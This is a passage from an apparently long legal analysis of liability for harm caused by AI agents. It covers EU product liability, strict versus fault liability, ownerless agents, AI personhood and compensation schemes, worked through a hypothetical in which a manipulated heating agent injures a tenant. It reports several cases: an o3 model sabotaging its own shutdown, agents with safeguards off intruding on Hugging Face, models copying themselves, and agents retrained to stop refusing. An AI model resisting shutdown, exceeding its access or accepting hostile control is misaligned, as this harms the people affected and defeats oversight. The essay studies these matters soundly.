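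National laws also differ. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer avoids liability if it proves that it chose and supervised the employee with proper care. A company that left its AI agent alone all night would find it hard to prove proper supervision. A German landlord is also liable under its contracts for the people it uses to perform them, but lawyers dispute whether this rule extends to software.

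### Software as a defective product

Product liability lets the tenant sue the software firm without having a contract with it or showing that it was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and expressly treats software, including cloud software, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December.

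The tenant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Damage includes personal injury and harm to her belongings, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. If the agent had only doubled her heating bill or refused her a flat because of her nationality, she would need another legal basis for her claim.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to learn after sale and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. In the recitals, the European Union states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This reverses Matthias's second premise for product liability, because the unpredictability he treats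 as an excuse becomes a reason to make the manufacturer pay. A software firm also cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in the manual.

### Who controlled the supplier's tool

The software firm's best reply is that the fault lay in the supplier's tool. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it authorised or consented to the connection, but according to the recitals, merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. The firm could therefore argue that it only made the connection possible and that someone else connected the tool.

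The tenant should therefore argue that the agent itself was defective because it accepted control tools from strangers, a defect that existed before the supplier made any offer. She could also sue the supplier, since its tool is software and thus a product in its own right. If the heating would have been safe without the tool and the tool was safe in ordinary buildings, each firm will say its own product was sound. The duty to consider connected products defeats that defence for the software firm if the connection was foreseeable, as it surely was for an agent sold to find and connect useful tools.

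A manufacturer might show that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates generally keeps control. The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That argument looks weak when a stranger has manipulated an agent, because researchers have repeatedly shown that this is possible.

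The housing company is mostly outside these rules because it only used the agent. A landlord that develops an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and one that substantially modifies a product may count if it then supplies the product or puts it into service. The directive therefore gives the tenant a good claim against the software firm but usually none against her landlord.

### Evidence and presumptions

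Once the tenant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the software firm to disclose relevant evidence, in understandable form if necessary. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both in several situations:

- It presumes a defect if the firm fails to disclose what the court ordered.
- It presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, for instance because it lacked a logging function that the law required.
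- It presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.
- It presumes the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes either or both if proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the point in question is likely.

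The firm can rebut each of these presumptions. For the last one, the tenant must show likelihood as well as difficulty, although Htin describes it as if difficulty alone were enough. She does not have to explain how the model works. If records show that the agent connected the tool at 3:05, the temperature fell at 3:12 and the pipe burst within the hour, a court could reasonably find a causal link likely.

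Logging gives her only limited help. The presumption about missing logs applies only if a law required those logs, and the AI Act's logging duties do not yet apply and may never cover the heating agent. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company, but the log may be gone long before that period ends.

### Which countries have the new rules

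Each EU member state must pass its own law to implement the Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and 12 had draft laws. Seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

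A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its new law in the official gazette on 27 October, and that the law lets courts order disclosure from third parties as well as defendants. A German tenant who sued only the software firm could therefore ask for the supplier's records. If the supplier refused, the court could impose penalties but would not presume a defect, and the supplier could withhold its trade secrets. The Irish government promised to meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that the government had published no draft.

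If a country is late in adopting the directive into national law, the tenant generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she might be able to sue the state for the damage its delay caused. Recovering her medical costs this way would take longer.

National laws will differ even when every country has one. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the defence that science could not have revealed the defect, and that Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording for the difficulty of proof. The old rules will continue to cover products marketed before the change, so the two regimes will overlap for about ten years, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An agent bought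 in October 2026 might move to the new regime if an update or its own learning substantially modifies it, because the recitals then treat it as a new product.

### Dangerous activities and dogs

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. The usual starting point in English-speaking countries is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner had to pay after water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. In modern American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

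The heating agent would probably fail this test. Heating flats is a very common activity, and if an €8,000 alarm removes most of the danger, reasonable care works. OpenAI's test of hacking agents with some safeguards turned off is closer to a reservoir above a mine, although the harm it caused to Hugging Face was not physical.

The law on animals provides a more flexible comparison. Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for what it does, but the owner of a dog is strictly liable only if he knew that the dog was unusually dangerous. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a "canine agentic framework" from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in which Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain classify AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them. The framework classes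 New York City's chatbot for businesses, which told employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, as a Pomeranian because it is low-risk and has a clear owner. A system that prioritises patients in an emergency room is a pit bull, whose owner needs closer regulation. Foxes and wolves represent systems with no owner.

The housing company's agent has an obvious owner, and its control over the heating of 2,000 flats makes it more like the pit bull than the Pomeranian. But a dog's breed doesn't change, whereas the agent was fairly harmless when it only booked plumbers and became dangerous when someone gave it access to the boilers. A classification would therefore have to depend on the agent's powers rather than the software's name.

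The old rule about known danger also works differently for software. When a dog bites a postman, its owner learns about the danger of that one dog, but if a copy of the heating agent accepts a dangerous tool in another city, the software firm learns that every copy might do the same. A court could reasonably treat the firm as knowing of the danger from then on, and the housing company as knowing once the firm had warned it.

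### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for decisions involving so many officials that it is hard to say who is responsible. Gardhouse and colleagues apply it to AI agents. Each company in the heating case could have prevented the injury, but each can argue that it should not be held responsible.

| Party | What it could have done | What it would probably argue |
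|---|---|---|
| Model company | Made the model harder to manipulate | It sold a general-purpose model and did not connect it to any boilers |
| Software firm | Required approval before the agent connected a new tool | The landlord chose to let the agent run without approvals |
| Tool supplier | Made its tool refuse unsafe temperatures | Its terms disclosed the override, and the agent accepted them |
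| Housing company | Installed a cold alarm or a fixed minimum temperature | It bought a product sold for unattended use and could not inspect it |

None of these answers rules out the company's part in the damage. The pipe would probably not have burst if any one of the four had taken the precaution in the middle column. The tenant's difficulty is finding out who did what from four sets of records, and she may face four defendants who each blame the other three.

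Joint and several liability relieves her of much of this. Suppose her damages are €100,000 and a court puts 40% of the responsibility on the software firm, 40% on the housing company and 20% on a supplier that has gone bankrupt. If each pays only its own share, she receives €80,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full €100,000 from either solvent company, which then has to pursue the others. The revised directive applies this rule to manufacturers liable for the same damage. The landlord's neglect of its pipes also does not reduce the amount the software firm owes her.

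In California, by contrast, defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but under a 1986 ballot measure each pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Evidence of other parties' fault, which AB 316 still permits, is therefore quite valuable to a defendant.

### How contracts move the loss

The companies involved may have agreed in advance which of them will ultimately pay. Software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability, often at about a year's fees, and may require the customer to reimburse the seller for claims by outsiders. Under such a cap, a housing company that pays a software firm €24,000 a year could generally recover no more than about €24,000 from the firm.

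If the tenant wins €100,000 from the housing company, the company can recover at most €24,000 from the software firm and must bear at least €76,000 itself. If she wins the same sum from the software firm, the firm can recover all of it from the housing company. In both cases the housing company bears most of the loss, although only the software firm could change the agent's code.

The directive prevents a contract from limiting the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, but it largely leaves national law to decide how businesses divide the loss among themselves. It even lets a manufacturer that builds a small software company's component into a larger product agree not to seek reimbursement from that company. National law sets some limits on what businesses can agree. In Britain, for example, a business that caps its liability for negligence in its standard terms may have to show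 that the cap is reasonable. The landlord would struggle to pass the loss on to its tenants, because EU consumer law treats terms that exclude liability for personal injury as likely to be unfair.

Shifting the loss to the customer can be reasonable. A landlord with 2,000 flats may know its pipes better than a software firm does, and a firm that bears less risk can charge less. The shift is a problem when a seller advertises an agent that runs all night but requires the customer, by contract, to review everything the agent does. A court deciding what safety people could expect should give more weight to the advertisement than to the contract.

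### Strict liability or fault

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by Steven Shavell, sets out the economic case for strict liability, which concerns how much of a risky activity people undertake as well as how carefully they do it. Suppose the €8,000 alarm prevents 80% of the expected loss, leaving €4,000 a year, and the agent saves €10,000 a year in fuel compared with fixed thermostats. Under a fault rule, the housing company takes reasonable care by buying the alarm, and it keeps the other €2,000 of the fuel savings. The injured tenants bear the remaining €4,000 loss, so the company and tenants together are €2,000 worse off than with the thermostats. Under strict liability, the company bears the full €12,000, which is more than the agent saves, so it switches the agent off at night.

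A court could in principle find it negligent to run the agent at all, as defenders of fault-based liability can point out. But courts are much more used to deciding whether a defendant should have taken a specific precaution, such as fitting an alarm, than whether its whole business method was worth the risk.

Strict liability's second advantage is that it is easier to prove. To prove fault, the tenant must reconstruct, mostly from the company's own records, what the company should have done on a night when none of its staff were there. With a no-fault claim, she doesn't have to show what was reasonable, but she must still prove causation and, for products, a defect. Companies object to the disclosure this requires. At a hearing reported in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry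 warned that weak protection for trade secrets could make products more expensive and endanger Germany as a place to do business. In what seems a proportionate response, the German parliament later added a procedure in which an independent expert examines sensitive material such as source code, and the other side at first sees it only through its lawyers.

The main argument for fault-based liability is that strict liability makes innovation more expensive. Htin fears that developers would pay for remote risks they could not foresee and for every misuse by their customers, which could stifle open-source development, whereas a negligence rule protects anyone who takes reasonable care. In the heating example, the added cost would be modest, since even without the alarm the expected loss of €20,000 a year comes to €10 per flat. The revised directive also exempts open-source software developed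 or supplied outside a commercial activity. The objection is stronger for a small firm, which may be unable to pay or insure against a single enormous claim.

Htin adds that strict liability suits static products, while negligence can impose a continuing duty to monitor systems that change. This was a fair criticism of the 1985 rules, but the new rules apply for as long as the manufacturer controls the product and cover missing security updates, so they already include much of the duty he wants.

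The better argument for fault-based liability is that users have control over the system. If the software firm pays for every accident, a landlord has less reason to write careful instructions or fix old pipes. But a firm that has compensated the tenant may recover money from a careless landlord, where national law and their contract allow it. The law could also make the deployer strictly liable, at least for physical injuries from systems it chooses to leave unattended. A landlord who decides that nobody needs to watch the boilers is better placed to bear that risk than the tenants.

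Fault-based liability and contract law work tolerably well between businesses. If the heating agent had only overpaid for valves, the loss would have fallen on the housing company, which could have protected itself by negotiating a better warranty, buying another agent or keeping a person in the purchasing department. The tenant had no such choices, so the case for strict liability is much stronger for injuries like hers.

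## Systems with no owner who can answer for them

Strict liability spares the tenant from proving fault, but she still needs somebody to sue. The housing company and the software firm have addresses and bank accounts, but the supplier may have neither. Suppose her lawyer traces the control tool to an agent built on an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone can download, change and run it. Several strangers have modified this copy. It runs on rented servers that someone paid for a year in advance in cryptocurrency, and nobody answers the lawyer's letters.

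An agent has no owner who can answer for it if its operator is unknown, insolvent, beyond the reach of the courts, or absent, for example because the company that started the agent has dissolved. Someone harmed by the agent could win a judgment against an insolvent operator but collect nothing. If the operator lives in a country that ignores foreign judgments, the injured person may be unable to collect even if the operator has money. If the operator is unknown, the injured person cannot name a defendant.

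When an AI system has no owner who can answer for it, the duties of providers and deployers apply to no one. No one keeps logs, responds to alarms or withdraws a bad version, and a regulator has no one to fine. California bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but that rule is useless when there is no defendant. The model's original developer is easier to find, but it may have given the model away years earlier and had no part in later changes.

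In the heating case, the tenant could still sue the companies that let the supplier's tool in. A break-in is a harder test. If the ownerless agent hacked the heating of a different landlord, who used no AI and had taken every reasonable precaution, and a pipe burst and injured someone, the victim would have nobody else to sue.

Such cases still seem rare. Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face intrusion as one version of a "wolf", the Berkman Klein team's term for a dangerous agent without an accountable owner, but the agents involved had an identifiable and solvent owner. Blycha and colleagues cite research, published by Anthropic in October 2026, suggesting that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. This is a capability rather than an incident, but an agent that used it could outlast both its operator and the rental contract.

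### Assets, duties and rights

One answer is to make the agent itself the defendant by giving it legal personality, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) follows the legal theorist Visa Kurki in treating this status as a bundle of separate legal positions, so a legislature could grant some and withhold others. An AI agent could become:

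- A bundle of assets that a court can reach. Maritime law already treats ships somewhat like this. A creditor can sue the ship itself, and the court can arrest it in port and sell it even if the owner never appears. An agent's digital wallet and prepaid server time could serve the same purpose.
- A holder of duties. The agent itself would have to obey certain laws, and a court could restrict it or shut it down for breaking them.
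- A holder of rights. The agent could own property for its own benefit, sue others and perhaps object to its own deletion.

The victim of the break-in needs only the assets. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue mainly against giving AI systems rights. They separate natural persons, whose rights they tie to consciousness, from juristic persons such as companies, which have rights for practical reasons. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and they warn that almost any right granted to AI, even in corporate form, would lead to others and gradually disempower people. That worry is reasonable for an agent that may keep its earnings, but it applies less to letting a court seize a wallet, which does not require the agent to have any rights.

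### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields signed an open letter against this status in 2018. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that no existing model of legal personhood fitted robots, because a status based on that of natural persons would give them human rights, while companies and trusts have human beings behind them.

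The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a scholar who believes governments share a reluctance to grant it. The ideas about insurance and a fund attracted less attention, although they would probably have helped victims more.

### A company without members

When the experts wrote that companies have human beings behind them, an American law professor, Shawn Bayern, had already questioned this. In a 2015 article, he argued that an AI system might be able to run a limited liability company (LLC) that nobody owned:

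1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner.
2. The operating agreement, which contains the company's internal rules, commits the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The founder withdraws, leaving the company without members.
4. The company remains a legal person, so the system can in effect own property and sign contracts through it.

The fourth step is the doubtful one, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern thought the operating agreement could sometimes exclude such a rule, but a court might well refuse to read the statute that way, because legislators hardly had ownerless software in mind. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring an LLC-like entity run entirely by an AI agent. It would have a single member, so somebody should remain identifiable.

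The victim of the break-in would be better off if the agent had one of Bayern's companies. A registered company has a name, an address for legal papers and perhaps some money, though its founder could have left it with only one dollar.

### American laws against AI personhood

Several US states have ruled out legal personality for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). It lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but FastDemocracy (2025), which tracks the bill, records that the companion bill became law on 28 April 2026. Oklahoma's bill passed the House 94 to 2 and then stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Bills were also pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri in June, and a Kentucky legislator proposed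 another in September (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

Not all of these measures would stop Bayern's company. As filed, *Tennessee House Bill HB0849* (Tennessee General Assembly, 2025) excludes AI and software from the definition of a person, but it includes companies and does not mention who runs them. Ohio's bill goes further. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), it would bar AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business, and would hold users liable.

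The Regulatory Review objects that the laws are permanent although the science of AI consciousness is unsettled, and suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. It accepts the sponsors' main concern that companies should not be able to shift liability onto their software. The statutes address that concern reasonably well, but they do not help the victim of the break-in, because she cannot find the user whom Ohio's law would hold liable.

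### Which AI is the person

A court that treated an agent as a defendant would have to decide what counts as a single agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open models to probe nearby networks. Three months later the FBI calls because one of these systems had used a defence contractor's network. The cheap models no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy that approved the connection.

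It is also unclear who the legal person would be in the Hugging Face intrusion. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and most ran on one model. If the model is the person, a penalty also falls on the 500 or so agents that stayed out. If each agent is a person, a €100,000 judgment split among the 700 comes to about €143 each, and those agents may have ceased to exist when the test ended. If the swarm is the person, the court has to decide which agents belonged to it and when. After updates, an agent whose model, instructions and memory have all changed may no longer be the one that did the damage.

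Arbel and colleagues want the law to draw these boundaries around shared goals. They compare AI copies to twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment cannot deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, the law has to punish both. It is an empirical question which pair AI copies resemble. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs, and models that resisted did so more often when told that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies. The evidence is thin because o3 is an old model and adding a sentence to a prompt can change behaviour for other reasons.

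Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. An act counts as the company's only if it carries the company's digital certificate. The AI in charge can give other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100, so outsiders don't have to count the agents inside. Because those agents need the company's money and computing power to achieve anything, Arbel and colleagues expect them to avoid acts that would cost it damages. This addresses the counting problem for agents inside an A-corp, but the agent in the break-in has no human owner and presents no certificate. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough, and look to legal mandates at points such as access to computing power.

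### A defendant without money

The argument for personality in the ownerless case has four steps:

1. An injured person should have someone to claim from.
2. When the owner has disappeared, no person or company can fill that role.
3. The agent is still there and can hold assets.
4. The law should therefore let the victim sue the agent.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) supports the second premise. It finds that ownership and guardianship, in which someone manages the agent's affairs, both fail once the human disappears and leaves an "orphan" AI. The third premise is weaker, because an agent that can hold assets may not have any.

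*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims could end up suing "assetless AI defendants" while the people who profited escape liability. *Operational Agency* (2026) likewise calls a liability shield the primary risk. Both warnings mainly concern agents that have owners, so a legislature might grant legal personality only to agents whose owners nobody can find, but that would give owners a reason to become hard to find.

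If the law required every AI person to hold minimum capital, as supporters of legal personality suggest in reply, a low minimum would still give owners little reason to prevent harm. The earlier example has a 1% yearly chance of a €2 million loss and an alarm that costs €8,000. If the AI person must hold €50,000 and its owner can lose no more than that, the owner's expected loss is €500 a year. The owner therefore saves money by leaving out the alarm, while the victims bear almost the whole risk.

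Compulsory insurance works better. Before the insurer's costs and profit, full cover would cost €20,000 a year without the alarm and €4,000 with one that prevents 80% of the loss, so the owner would save €16,000 by spending €8,000 on the alarm. But once an insurer will pay, legal personality adds very little. In the EU, a pedestrian hit by a car can claim directly from the driver's insurer without the car being a legal person. Neither capital nor insurance helps against an agent that never registers, which is the problem legal personality was meant to solve.

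### Paying victims without personality

The table compares five routes that leave the agent without legal personality.

| Route | Who pays the victim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The deployer's insurer, using premiums from all insured deployers | Operators who never buy cover |
| Compensation fund | Companies that pay a levy, or taxpayers | Harm that nobody can link to an AI agent |
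| Nuclear-style pool | The responsible company's insurer, then the whole industry | Losses above the cap, and agents from outside the industry |
| Duties on hosts and payment services | A host or payment service that broke its duty | Hijacked computers and hosts abroad |
| Law-following design | Nobody, because the aim is prevention | Models that someone has retrained to disobey |

Only the fund is designed for cases where nobody can find the person responsible. Car accidents provide a model here too. EU countries must have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau does this with money from insurers, so insured drivers cover the cost through their premiums. A yearly levy of €50 on each of 10,000 insured deployers of AI agents would raise €500,000, enough to pay €100,000 for each of five injuries. Harvard Magazine reports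 that Jordi Weinstock, of the Berkman Klein team, has suggested both industry-funded insurance pools and government compensation funds.

A pedestrian can usually prove that a car hit her, but a tenant injured by cold when her heating fails may be unable to show whether an AI agent, a human hacker or a faulty valve caused the failure. Administrators of a compensation fund limited to injuries caused by AI agents would spend much of their time on that question. A legislature could avoid it by requiring large landlords to insure tenants against injuries from the heating system, whatever the cause. Tenants could then be compensated without anyone having to find the agent, though they would probably pay for the insurance through their rent.

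For much larger losses, some experts look to the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 American law on nuclear accidents. Operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Their liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about the rest. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at an October event in Washington discussed a similar scheme for AI but expected it to be hard to price, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share vulnerabilities. Shared vulnerabilities also threaten the pool, because one flaw could expose many AI companies to claims just when they have to help pay for each other's losses, whereas reactors rarely fail together.

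Congress could extend such a pool to ownerless agents by requiring it to pay for harm caused by any agent built on a member's model. The developer of an open-weight model would then share the cost of harm resulting from changes that strangers made, and might stop publishing its models.

### Hosts and payment services

A hosting company, unlike an insurer, can switch the agent off. It also has a contract and a bank account, so a court can enforce duties against it. Arbel and colleagues compare identifying agents to the know-your-customer rules that require banks to check who their clients are. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that an agent without an owner could not join, and participating organisations would turn such an agent away. A host that rented servers to an anonymous customer, or ignored a warning about one, might have to compensate the victim, but the victim would receive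 nothing from a host that had made every required check.

Broad duties would also lead platforms to block harmless agents, because a platform that is liable for admitting harmful agents but not for refusing harmless ones will refuse too many. A duty to refuse only unidentified agents would limit this, and it fits the proposal by Pattison and colleagues that agents declare who authorised them. The duty should apply to server and payment services before ordinary websites, where people have better reasons to stay anonymous.

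Some software has no host that could refuse to run it. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service for concealing the origin of cryptocurrency that ran partly on programs nobody could alter or remove. A federal appeals court held in November 2024 that those programs were not property, because nobody could own them, and that the Treasury therefore could not block them. An AI agent is easier to stop because it needs far more computing power, which somebody has to supply. But if it spread to thousands of hijacked home computers, authorities would have no single company to order to shut it down.

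### Agents designed to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse seriously unlawful acts, even when the person in charge demands them. Such an agent would not have broken into the landlord's heating system. The refusal is part of the agent, so it still works after the owner has vanished. The law could treat these agents as "legal actors" that have duties without being legal persons or holding rights.

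An agent designed to refuse unlawful actions would need to recognise them, which is easier for a break-in than for carelessness. It could also injure someone without breaking any law, and the design would not compensate the victim. The greater weakness is that anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. A legislature could require developers to test how easily this can be done before they publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.
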